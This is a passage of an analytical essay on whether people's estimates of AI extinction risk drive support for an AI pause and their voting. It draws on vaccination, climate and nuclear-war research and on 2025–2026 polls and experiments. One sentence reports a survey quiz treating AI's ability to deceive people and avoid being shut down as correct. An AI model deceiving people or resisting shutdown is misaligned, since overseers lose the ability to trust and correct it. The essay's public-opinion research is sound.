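Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey came closer to covering what this test needs. It asked about the likelihood of significant harm to humanity, trust in the companies developing AI, and support for a pause. The verbal answers to the harm question included percentages, and two-thirds of adults chose a probability of 61% or more if companies develop advanced AI without proper safeguards.

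The institute reported each result as a total. With the individual answers, an analyst could test whether, among people who trusted the companies equally, those who gave higher probabilities were more supportive of a pause. The test would still concern significant harm rather than extinction, but it would use probability ranges and measure support for a pause directly.

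## Comparing the result with studies of other hazards

No published AI survey seems to have compared percentage estimates of extinction risk with separate measures of worry and distrust. Psychologists have made similar comparisons for influenza and have studied related questions about everyday dangers, climate change and nuclear war. Feelings about a hazard usually predict what people do or support better than probability judgments do, though probability judgments often have some predictive power too. The most striking result in favor of feelings comes from a survey that did not ask about probability.

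### Feeling at risk from influenza

Weinstein, Kwitel and McCaul (2007) interviewed 428 students, faculty and staff at three universities in the autumn, before influenza vaccine was available. Early the next year they asked the same people whether they had been vaccinated.

| What the autumn questions measured | Correlation with later vaccination | Variation explained by this alone |
|---|---|---|
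| Anticipated regret | 0.45 | 20% |
| Feeling at risk or vulnerable | 0.44 | 19% |
| Size of the probability | 0.30 | 9% |
| Agreement with statements about the probability | 0.25 | 6% |

One explanation is that people can estimate a probability without being moved by it, whereas feeling vulnerable pushes them to act. Renner and Reuter, in *Predicting vaccination using numerical and affective risk perceptions*, similarly argue that worry and a sense of threat were stronger predictors than numerical estimates in the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Anticipated regret may predict vaccination well simply because someone who expects to regret skipping the vaccine has more or less decided that it is worth having. Asking people whether they would regret it if governments failed to pause AI would have the same flaw, since it almost repeats the question of whether they support a pause.

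How much the probability judgment adds to feeling at risk depends on how closely the two are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5:

coefficient of the probability judgment = (0.30 − 0.44 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.11

The judgment would then add about one percentage point to the variation explained. It would add three points if the correlation were 0.3, and nothing if the correlation were about 0.7.

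The answer format also mattered in the vaccination study. Of the four scales for the size of the probability, a seven-point verbal scale predicted best, so Elsey and Moss's verbal question about extinction may have predicted support for a pause better than a percentage question would have. The agree-or-disagree format, which Bullock and colleagues used to ask about extinction, was the weakest predictor.

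Liao, Wong and Fielding (2013), in *Comparison of Different Risk Perception Measures in Predicting Seasonal Influenza Vaccination*, ran much the same test on 505 students and employees of a Hong Kong university, who completed online surveys in early 2009 and early 2010. Feeling at risk was a better predictor of vaccination than a probability judgment, with a coefficient of 0.25. The probability judgment was in turn a better predictor than general beliefs about the risk, also with a coefficient of 0.25. (These coefficients come from logistic regression, so they are not comparable with the correlations above.)

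Perceived probability predicts behavior reasonably well across a larger body of research. In *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Risk Perception and Health Behavior*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) combined 34 studies of adult vaccination with 15,988 participants. The average correlation between perceived likelihood of illness and vaccination was 0.26. This link is modest, but it is close to what Weinstein and colleagues found and appeared across many samples.

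Poorly worded questions may make perceived probability look like a weaker predictor than it is. Brewer (2004) pointed out that two people who both call their risk low can differ greatly in their interest in protection, because the question doesn't say what to assume about their own behaviour. Someone who plans to get vaccinated, for example, may reasonably call their risk low because they expect the vaccine to protect them. Respondents to an AI survey can't remove the risk of extinction themselves, but the same problem arises if they expect governments to act.

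Experimental evidence also suggests that probability matters. In *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, Maddux and Rogers (1983) had 153 undergraduate smokers read made-up essays that gave different probabilities of harm from smoking. Students who read that harm was more probable reported stronger intentions to quit. So did students who read that quitting was more effective at reducing the risk.

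### Severity against probability

Sjöberg (1999), in *Consequences of perceived risk*, raised a different objection to relying on probability, concluding that severity rather than probability drives demand for risk reduction. In two studies, people's ratings of how large a risk is depended mostly on how probable they thought the harm was, while their demand for risk reduction depended mostly on how severe it would be. Some people rated the risk of catching a cold at least as high as the risk of getting AIDS. The first study covered a mixture of trivial and potentially fatal risks, and the second, of home insurance customers, gave the same result.

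On this view, people ask for protection from outcomes they could not bear, and care little about how likely those outcomes are. If that applies to AI, someone who cannot bear the thought of extinction might want a pause whether they put the chance at 1% or 30%.

But comparing very different hazards can make severity look decisive even when people take probability fully into account. Suppose that someone judges each hazard by multiplying its probability by its severity:

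| Hazard | Probability | Severity (a cold = 1) | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching a cold | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Burglary | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| House fire | 0.5% | 5,000 | 25 |

This person's demand for protection rises with severity and falls with probability, although the calculation weights both equally. This happens because severity varies 5,000-fold across the three hazards, while probability varies only 180-fold. When people judge a single hazard, however, demand can rise with probability. A neighbour who agrees about the severity of a house fire but puts the chance at 1% has twice as much reason to want protection, solely because of the higher probability. The question about AI concerns a single hazard, so Sjöberg's result may not carry over to it.

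Slovic replied in *Are trivial risks the greatest risks of all?* (1999) that many studies show that both probability and severity influence protective behaviour, and he blamed Sjöberg's research designs for the different results. Sjöberg answered in *Consequences matter, ‘risk’ is marginal* (2000) that most of the studies Slovic cited were misleading or irrelevant, and added two new studies.

The vaccination research supports Slovic. In Brewer and colleagues' meta-analysis, the severity of the illness had an average correlation of 0.16 with vaccination, well below the 0.26 for likelihood. The calculation above would lead us to expect this, since people deciding about one vaccine are all judging the same disease.

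Groups that think a hazard is more likely and worry more about it do not always want more protection from it. Lund, Nordfjærn and Rundmo found that in Norway, younger adults gave higher probabilities of accidents in private transport than people over 50. The youngest group also worried more about injuries, but wanted less done to reduce the risk. These are differences between age groups, so individuals who gave higher probabilities or worried more could still have tended to want more done.

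### Emotions and climate policy

Of these studies, the climate study has the outcome most similar to the one in the AI question, support for government policies. *The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition* (Smith and Leiserowitz, 2013) analysed a nationally representative survey of 1,001 US adults from December 2009 and January 2010. Respondents rated how strongly they felt each of ten emotions when thinking about global warming, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very strongly). They also rated their support for nine policies, including regulating carbon dioxide and raising petrol taxes, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a single score. The regressions included only the 837 people who had answered all the questions used in them.

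| Predictors in the model | Variation in policy support explained |
|---|---|
| Politics, religion, gender and race | 23% |
| Whether global warming is a good or bad thing | 28% |
| The first image that came to mind | 33% |
| Egalitarian and individualist values | 37% |
| Ten emotions | 50% |
| All of these | 59% |

Worry was the strongest predictor in the emotions model, with a standardized coefficient of 0.49. In the full model, which included all the other predictors, its coefficient fell to 0.25 but was still the largest. At that size, a person whose worry is one standard deviation higher scores about 0.18 points higher on a four-point scale of policy support. The question about whether global warming is good or bad resembles the general attitude questions in AI surveys. Its coefficient fell from 0.53 on its own to 0.10 in the full model, so a broad good-or-bad judgment accounted for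 little of what worry explained.

Smith and Leiserowitz drew on the theory of "risk as feelings", which holds that people often judge risks by quick emotional reactions rather than deliberate analysis. They suggested that worry helps because it keeps people thinking about a problem and looking for solutions, whereas intense fear can make them turn away.

Fear had a coefficient of about zero in both models. A simpler possible explanation than turning away is that fear had a correlation of 0.67 with worry, so it may have added little to the prediction once worry was included. Extinction estimates could have a coefficient near zero in a regression that includes worry for the same reason.

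None of the study's models included a probability estimate, so it does not show that worry predicts policy support better than probability does. Worry about global warming also requires some belief that it is real. People who answered the question about images with a sceptical remark were much less supportive of the policies, with a coefficient of −0.46 in the model of images alone. This shrank to −0.08 in the full model, which suggests that the emotions and other predictors captured much of the effect of disbelief. Some of worry's apparent influence may therefore come from the belief that global warming is real, which the survey did not measure directly.

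A later study, *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, found a far weaker link between emotions and support for climate policy. It measured "incidental" emotions, meaning how people felt at the time rather than how they felt about climate change. Ten of these emotions, together with gender, explained only 5.2% of the variation in support, compared with 50% in the earlier study. Fear was associated with more support (0.20) and dread with less (−0.24), while worry had no clear association (0.03). The difference between the two studies suggests that emotions predict policy views mainly when they are about the issue itself. Such emotions already include a judgment about the hazard, so they are hard to separate from an estimate of its probability.

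### Expectations of nuclear war

Nuclear war is the hazard most like extinction from AI, and social scientists studied public expectations of it intensively in the 1980s. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies of what people believed, felt and did about it. On average, respondents put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at about one in three in Pittsburgh and one in two in Chicago. Most people seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing to prevent it, yet 77% of Americans supported a mutual freeze, in which both superpowers would stop adding to their nuclear arsenals.

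These totals show that a policy to reduce a catastrophic risk can win broad support even when people don't often worry about the risk. But we can't tell from them whether people who gave higher probabilities were more in favor of the freeze.

Fiske reports that Tyler and McGraw (1983) found that antinuclear activists and survivalists (people who prepare shelters and stores of food) both thought nuclear war relatively likely. Activists believed that people could prevent a nuclear war but not survive one, while survivalists believed the reverse and reported little worry. Other studies that Fiske cites did not find higher estimates in these groups, so this finding is uncertain. If it is right, people with similar estimates can act in opposite ways, depending on what they think would work. Researchers surveying people about AI should therefore ask whether they think a pause would reduce the risk,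 and test whether extinction estimates predict support mainly among those who say yes.

*Attitudes Toward Nuclear Disarmament and Antinuclear Activism* (Darland, 1985) provides the clearest example of a probability scale predicting activism well. Darland compared 34 members of antinuclear groups and other activists in Michigan with 59 non-activists, mostly students. Both groups rated the chance of nuclear war within five years, within 20 years and within their lifetimes on a scale from 0 (almost impossible) to 6 (almost inevitable). Activists averaged 4.0 and non-activists 2.5, on either side of the 50–50 point. The table shows how closely this scale and others correlated with a score for antinuclear activity.

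| Scale | Correlation with activism |
|---|---|
| Concern about nuclear war | 0.73 |
| Likelihood of nuclear war | 0.66 |
| Emotional reactions | 0.61 |
| Severity of the aftermath | 0.57 |
| Extent of the destruction | 0.34 |

Here likelihood was a better predictor than emotional reactions or either measure of severity. It might also have kept much of its predictive strength in a model that included concern. Darland's scales had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another. If likelihood and concern were correlated at that level, likelihood would have a coefficient of 0.40 in that model.

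The correlations are probably higher than they would be in the general public. More than a third of the sample were activists, who are rare in the population, and combining two contrasting groups exaggerates the correlations between traits on which they differ. Almost all the scales also seemed to reflect a single outlook. A factor analysis, which looks for common dimensions behind a set of answers, found only one, and it accounted for 84% of the variation that the scales shared. This fits the account in which the estimate reflects a general attitude. Darland also tried to measure political trust but dropped the scale because respondents kept qualifying their answers, so the study doesn't show whether distrust explains the link.

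Other studies from the period also found that people's estimates of a risk were related to their feelings about it. *The possibility of nuclear war*, a dissertation based on a cross-section of Americans, found that people who gave higher probabilities of nuclear war tended to report more distress about it.

More distress does not necessarily change policy views. In November 1983, American television showed *The Day After*, a drama about the aftermath of a nuclear attack. Dozens of studies examined its effects, and Fiske concluded that the film made people think more about nuclear war and made some of them more worried for at least a couple of weeks, but had no measurable effect on their policy preferences. Support for a nuclear freeze was already high and the film did not discuss policy, so preferences had limited room to change. The film also did not alter people's estimates of the likelihood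 of war, so these studies can't show whether a higher estimate would have changed their policy preferences.

Newer research has not settled the matter. In *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) identified 256 articles on the subject published since the end of the Cold War. They found renewed interest but no coherent research community. They distinguish beliefs, such as the perceived likelihood of nuclear war, from worry and from action.

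### How extinction from AI differs

Everyone who imagines human extinction imagines the same outcome, whereas people can disagree about how bad a case of influenza would be. Severity can therefore explain less of the difference in people's support, which leaves more for probability to explain. This makes Sjöberg's objection weaker for extinction than for a mixture of hazards. People may still differ in how much they care about distant generations, or in whether they can picture extinction at all. Because the outcome is so bad, support may also stop rising once people's estimates pass a very low probability.

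Nobody has experienced human extinction, whereas someone who catches influenza every other winter has good grounds both for a high estimate of their risk and for feeling vulnerable. Estimates of extinction risk are therefore likely to be noisier and to depend more on a person's general view of AI. Worry about AI can come from experience, such as losing a job or seeing a convincing fake video, which is a reason to expect it to predict policy support better than the estimate does. Nuclear war was just as remote from most people's experience. In Darland's sample, its perceived likelihood predicted activism but was closely related to a wider outlook.

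In the vaccination studies, feeling at risk predicted vaccination better than probability judgments did (0.44 against 0.30). Worry may have a smaller advantage over extinction estimates in predicting support for a pause. Getting vaccinated takes time and effort, which favors a feeling that prompts people to act over a probability judgment that does not, whereas telling a pollster that you support a pause takes almost no effort. A smaller advantage would be consistent with Elsey and Moss's finding that extinction answers still predicted support for a pause among equally worried people.

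Opinions are also easier to predict than later behaviour. The US National Cancer Institute's *Perceived Severity* (2020) describes a review in which the perceived severity of a disease was weakly associated with people's intentions and current behaviour, but not with their later behaviour. Respondents who report their risk estimates and policy views in the same sitting can adjust one to fit the other, which people can't do when the outcome is whether they get vaccinated months later. Correlations in AI surveys should therefore be higher than those in the vaccination studies, even if beliefs about extinction influence people no more than beliefs about influenza do.

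## Finding out whether the estimate causes the support

Campaigners need to know whether changing a person's extinction estimate changes their support for a pause. A survey finding that estimates predict support, even among people with the same worry and distrust, would not show this. The coefficients that Bullock and colleagues published can't show it either, because each person answered only once.

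### Other ways a link can arise

**Something else may influence both people's risk estimates and their support for a pause.** The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of extinction risk from AI, asks Americans to list the three most likely causes of human extinction. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share who name AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 34% in 2026. It adds that people who name AI often support a government-mandated pause, as do some who don't. But people who think of AI unprompted probably follow technology news more closely, and that alone might make them favour a pause.

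Statistical controls account only for the causes that a survey measures well, while randomizing who receives information also accounts for the others. If researchers randomly choose who reads evidence about extinction, the readers and non-readers will have similar levels of distrust, pessimism and interest in the news, so these can't explain a later difference in support.

**Support may come first.** Someone who wants a pause because AI threatens their job may report a high extinction estimate because it strengthens the case. Interviewing the same people repeatedly can show which answer tends to change first. The usual analysis predicts support in the second interview from both answers in the first:

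later support = b × earlier support + c × earlier estimate

If *c* is above zero, people with high estimates later become more supportive than others who started out equally supportive. Swapping the two answers tests whether support predicts later estimates.

With only two interviews, noisy answers can produce a false result. Suppose that nobody changes their mind, that estimates and support have a correlation of 0.4, and that people's two answers about support have a correlation of only 0.7 because the question is imprecise. Then:

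c = (0.4 − 0.4 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.14

The earlier estimate seems to predict a change in support even though nobody's opinion has changed. With three or more interviews, an analyst can instead compare each person's answers over time to see whether their support rises after their estimate does. This removes the influence of stable traits, but not of events, such as an AI accident, that change both answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed more than 1,000 people twice in 2026, so such a study is practical, but nobody seems to have published one on extinction estimates.

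**The questionnaire may create the link.** Lundgren and Tallberg list a question about whether AI is a risk only two places before one about whether AI requires regulation. People who have just called AI a risk may feel they ought to support regulation. Pollsters can check for this by asking a random half of the sample about extinction first and the other half about policy first. If support is higher among those who answered the extinction question first, that question has raised it. Pollsters can also compare the correlation between risk estimates and support in the two halves. With 1,000 people in each, a difference of more than about 0.09 would be unlikely by chance.

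Finding the same correlation in both halves is only partly reassuring, because people may match their second answer to their first whatever the order. Asking the two questions in separate interviews, at least a week apart, is a stronger check. Using different answer formats also limits the effect of people's habit of agreeing with survey statements.

### The Harvard talk

Kestin and Soares surveyed the same people before and after an attempt to persuade them. On March 11, 2026, Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing might understand human values better. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended,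 and 89 completed the anonymous survey both before and after.

Attendees' median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the change, because those figures are the midpoints of two answer bands, 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median can jump 20 points when a few people move up a band. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of attendees chose the same band both times.

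Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a net gain of about two people. At most, it could have risen seven points. Strong agreement had more room to grow and rose from 73% to 85%, or by about 11 people. The rise in total agreement therefore understates how much the audience's views on priority moved.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most:

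| Familiarity with the arguments before the talk | Attendees | Gave a higher estimate | Gave a lower estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this pattern if the arguments changed people's minds, since experts had already heard them. But newcomers may also be more inclined to give the answer a speaker seems to want.

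The study had no control group, so it can't show how the same people would have answered after an hour of something else. People often change such answers for little reason. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), an informal US poll for the research project AI Impacts, Nathan Young and a co-author asked people for an estimate before and after a short argument. Afterwards, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. In the Harvard study, 33% raised theirs and 7% lowered it, a difference too lopsided to be noise alone. Social pressure could also explain it, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the results overstate the change.

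Even if the talk changed the estimates, the study provides little evidence about support for policy, because the survey had no questions about a pause or any law. Kestin and Soares also did not report whether the people whose estimates rose were the same people who came to agree strongly. The 11 or so extra people who strongly agreed could all be among the 60 whose estimates did not rise.

### Experiments with messages about extinction

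The experiment that comes closest to testing this changed both people's estimates of extinction risk and their support for regulation or a pause. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an Oxford master's dissertation for which 1,200 Americans were randomly divided into four groups. One group read a frightening article about AI risk, one read a hopeful article about efforts to reduce the risk, one read a mixture of the two, and the fourth was the control. The questions about the likelihood of extinction, a pause and a federal agency were modelled on those in the Rethink Priorities survey.

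The frightening article raised perceived extinction risk the most and the hopeful one the least. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The frightening article also increased support for a six-month pause the most. But all three articles increased support for a federal agency. Average support for the agency was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the articles were not statistically significant.

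The article that raised risk perceptions most also raised support for the pause most, but it was not the most effective at raising support for the agency. Elsey and Moss found a similar difference between the pause and the agency without an experiment. Johanna thinks the hopeful article succeeded partly because it made regulation seem more effective. The dissertation used only one article of each kind and, by its author's account, tested too many things without firm hypotheses, so these results need to be replicated.

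Both answers also changed in an earlier study by the Existential Risk Observatory, which showed Americans news articles and videos about AI in April 2023, with 50 people for each item. The Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* reports that the average extinction estimate rose by 4 to 11 percentage points in every group. Its *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* reports that the share who said AI laboratories should pause rose from 24% to 39% on average, and that support for a government-imposed pause rose from 22% to 35%. Support for a pause fell only in a group shown a Fox News item, even though that group's average estimate rose. Chance could easily explain this in a group of 50. The study had no control group.

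Researchers sometimes use a message to work out how much the belief matters:

effect of the estimate on support = change in support / change in the estimate

In the Observatory's groups, estimates rose by about 8 points on average and support for a laboratory pause rose by 15. Dividing the second figure by the first gives nearly two points of support for each point of risk. At that rate, raising the average estimate by about another 32 points would bring support to 100%. The ratio is probably far too high, because the calculation assumes that a message affects support only by changing the estimate. Several of the items argued directly for a pause. The two groups with the most support afterwards, at 54%, had watched a CNN video on why AI experiments "must be paused" and a CNBC one on why AI "needs a six-month pause". Johanna's hopeful article had a milder form of the same problem, since it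 made regulation seem more likely to work.

The largest experiments on extinction messages don't settle whether raising people's risk estimates changes their support for policy. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024 that randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to see headlines about AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits, or to see none. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, so a higher rating need not mean a higher estimate that extinction will happen.

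Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies in the second experiment, which had 3,000 participants, but the main article doesn't report those results. They published their data, so another researcher could check whether the catastrophe headlines increased that support.

Two studies that critics of extinction messages often cite did not test whether people's risk estimates cause their policy support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about extinction scored lowest overall, and those about jobs and children scored highest. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about harms closer to people's everyday lives, partly because reminders of death make people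 defensive. But they measured neither extinction estimates nor policy views, so the study can't show whether the messages changed either one.

How compelling people find a message is also not a good guide to how much it raises their risk estimates. The AI Impacts poll included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Respondents rated it the third most compelling of eleven arguments for AI risk, yet it was the third worst at raising their estimates.

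The other study is a randomized trial that the research group Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. Extinction scored 14 on an index where environmental harms scored 100. The index compares how well each subject mobilises people, but the account gives no results for extinction estimates or support for a pause. Willingness to act can't substitute for these results, because someone may raise their estimate, come to favour a pause and still not sign a petition.

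### When beliefs or feelings move and policy views don't

Research on other risks suggests that a message can change how people see a danger without changing what they want done about it. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. They had 2,440 US adults read forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. The earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but did not meaningfully change their support for retraining workers or for a universal basic income.

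*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the same change in feeling had different effects on support for two policies. Its system uses AI suggestions to help people write a story about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. In separate experiments, some participants wrote about a medical appointment delayed by cuts to science funding or about a cyberattack on satellites. Others read an expert-written story on the same subject or wrote about something unrelated. The table shows how much more the personal story changed each answer, in standard deviations.

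| Subject and comparison | How close the risk felt | Policy support |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security, against the expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security, against unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Making the risk feel closer had little effect on support for science funding and a much larger effect on support for satellite security. Part of the difference may come from how Ashkinaze and colleagues measured policy support, with two questions in the first experiment and seven in the second. People who knew little about the subject were also more affected, as at Harvard. Most Americans have probably heard more about AI than about satellite security, so a message about AI may change their views less.

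Ashkinaze and colleagues also ran a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of a message's effect passes through an intermediate answer, here the feeling of closeness. In that analysis, closeness accounted for an increase of 0.33 standard deviations in support for science funding, compared with unrelated writing. The total effect was only 0.10, so if that estimate is right, something else about the exercise reduced support by about 0.23. That is possible, but people who felt closer to the issue may simply have been more supportive already. Ashkinaze and colleagues randomized the writing task and not the feeling, so they say their analysis does not identify a cause. Reading such an analysis as causal is a common mistake, and the same caution applies to Johanna's finding that fear accounted for much of the frightening article's effect.

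In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental effects made people more optimistic about those effects and less supportive of regulation. This result fits the belief account, but the belief that changed was not about extinction.

### The reasons people give

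A simpler approach is to ask people why they hold their views. In its 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults, the Future of Life Institute presented human "replacement" and "extinction" as the top reasons not to develop advanced AI. The full results are in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm's report. Respondents read a description of superhuman AI and rated six risks as good or bad reasons not to develop it:

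| Risk of superhuman AI | Good reason not to develop it |
|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% |
| AI becoming impossible to control | 66% |
| Concentration of power in its creators | 65% |
| AI replacing human decision-making | 65% |
| AI improving beyond human intervention | 64% |
| Transformation of human society and values | 61% |

Extinction ties for the highest rating, but the highest and lowest ratings are only five points apart. If extinction were the main reason for people's opposition, we would expect it to stand out. Ratings this close fit a general unease about superhuman AI at least as well.

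People can also call something a good reason without being moved by it. A respondent who puts the chance of extinction at zero can sensibly say that potential extinction would be a good reason not to build something. Solving major scientific challenges was rated a good reason to develop superhuman AI by 67% of adults, so at least a third endorsed both this reason and the one about extinction. Their position on development must depend on how they weigh the two, which the ratings don't measure.

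People who scored high on a quiz about AI's current abilities were much more likely than those who scored low to call extinction a good reason (79% against 48%). This was the widest gap for any of the six risks. It might mean that people take extinction more seriously as they learn more, but it could also arise because people already inclined to believe the worst of AI were more likely to score well. The quiz asked whether AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and the correct answer to both was yes.

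People are no better at reporting how a message changed them. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which participants spent about three minutes on material about AI's catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. They may have inferred these changes from the material's obvious purpose. Someone who had always wanted regulation might also say they were now "more supportive" just to express that support.

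To test whether a stated reason affects support for a pause, pollsters could leave it out for a random half of respondents. For example, that half could read a description of superhuman AI that lists every risk except extinction, while the other half reads the full list. If both halves supported a pause equally, mentioning extinction did not raise support. The risk could still influence respondents' views, because many people already know about it.

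### A more conclusive experiment

A stronger design would randomly assign people to four groups. One would read evidence that extinction from AI is likelier than most people think, and another would read evidence that it is less likely. Neither text would mention any policy, describe the companies or try to frighten readers. A third group would read about whether a pause could work, and a fourth about something unrelated. The researchers would ask about support for a pause in a separate survey a week later, to make it harder for participants to match their answers. They would also ask about distrust and worry, to check whether the texts had changed those as well as the estimate.

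Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose that raising the estimate by one standard deviation raises support by 0.3, and that the text raises it by a quarter of a standard deviation. Support would rise by only 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 standard deviations. With the same 5% limit on false positives and 80% power as before, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.075² ≈ 2,800

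An experiment with groups of 300, about the size of Johanna's, can reliably detect only effects of at least 0.23 standard deviations. If the four groups in Menon and Zhang's experiment were equal in size, comparing everyone who read a forecast with the control group would reliably detect effects as small as about 0.13 standard deviations. An experiment of either size could therefore find no change in policy views even if the estimate affected them. The cheapest remedy is a more persuasive text. If the text moved the estimate twice as far, the experiment would need only about 700 people in each group.

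If people's risk estimates affect their support for a pause, the text that raises estimates should raise support and the text that lowers them should reduce it, especially among people who think a pause would work. The text that lowers estimates is most useful for studying popular measures such as safety standards, because support for them has much more room to fall than to rise.

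## Moving from policy support to issue priority and votes

Even if a high extinction estimate makes someone favour a pause, it may not affect their vote. For AI to influence their vote, they must care about it enough to weigh it against issues such as the cost of living or immigration, and they must see a difference between the candidates on AI. A policy poll would count someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% and wants a pause as a supporter, but if that person votes on grocery prices, their vote gives politicians no reason to act on AI.

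Policy support, *issue priority* (whether a respondent names AI among the issues that matter most to them) and vote choice need separate tests, because extinction estimates could predict policy support well and the other two hardly at all. The reverse is also possible. When nearly everyone wants safety rules, estimates can do little to separate supporters from opponents, but they might still predict which voters would abandon a candidate over those rules.

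### Who ranks AI as a top issue

The only published result that links extinction beliefs to issue priority seems to be from The Argument, an online magazine, which polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In the results, discussed by Jain, the magazine's director of political data, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

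Subtracting 25% from 27% leaves about 2% of voters who both thought extinction likely and prioritised AI. The other figures follow from that.

| Group | Share of voters | Share of voters who are in this group and prioritise AI | Rate within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction likely | 27% | 2% | 7% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 4% | 5% |

If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be 1.6% (27% × 6%), which is close to 2%. Rounding makes even the direction of the relationship uncertain. The 27% and the 25% could each be off by half a point, so the overlap could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. At 1%, people who think extinction likely would be less likely than others to prioritise AI (about 4% against at least 6%). At 3%, they would be at least twice as likely (11% against 5% or less). Unrounded figures might not settle the direction either, because the two-point gap in the table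 has a margin of error of about two points.

The poll rules out a strong link between prioritising AI and thinking extinction likely. The correlation is about 0.04, and rounding could raise it to 0.15 at most. The small number of people who prioritise AI only partly explains this, because the correlation could still have reached 0.42 if all of them had thought extinction likely. Only about a third did, so most voters who rank AI highly probably do so for other reasons, such as jobs.

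The question asked about likelihood in words rather than percentages, so "everyone else" probably includes voters who put the chance of extinction at 10%. The table may therefore understate the link. According to the poll's headline, a quarter of voters "don't care" about the danger, but that group would include a voter who ranks AI third. The Argument reserves its full tables for paying subscribers, and the free results are not broken down by worry or by distrust of AI companies.

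### Rating AI alone or against other issues

AI looks far more important when pollsters ask about it alone. In a Fox News poll reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026), 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Two weeks later, 6% of respondents in The Argument's poll put AI in their top two issues.

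In other polls, too, few people choose AI over all other issues. In June 2026, Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked people to name the most important political issue in their own words. The economy came first with 34%, and AI was not among the published categories, which went as low as 1%, for climate. In an October NBC News poll that offered AI data centres as an answer, 3% of voters chose them as the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

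The gap between policy support and votes continued after the congressional midterm elections on November 3. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, a figure that *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) traces to the NBC exit poll. But Brent Buchanan, the founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last in his firm's post-election polling, at 1% of what drove people's votes. Voters in the same polling still wanted action on AI. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

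These results are compatible because a voter can call several things a major factor. Hiscott and Hendrycks note that more people cited other factors, including corruption and the cost of living. It is also not entirely clear what the 56% refers to, because Reason describes the exit-poll item as "AI data centers" rather than AI and data centres. Someone worried about their electricity bill could call data centres a major factor without holding any view on AI regulation.

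Asking people to rank issues is a better way to test their extinction estimates than asking whether they support regulation. Someone who dislikes AI can call extinction likely and regulation urgent without weighing AI against other issues, but ranking AI first requires putting it ahead of issues such as the economy.

### Why belief may not become priority

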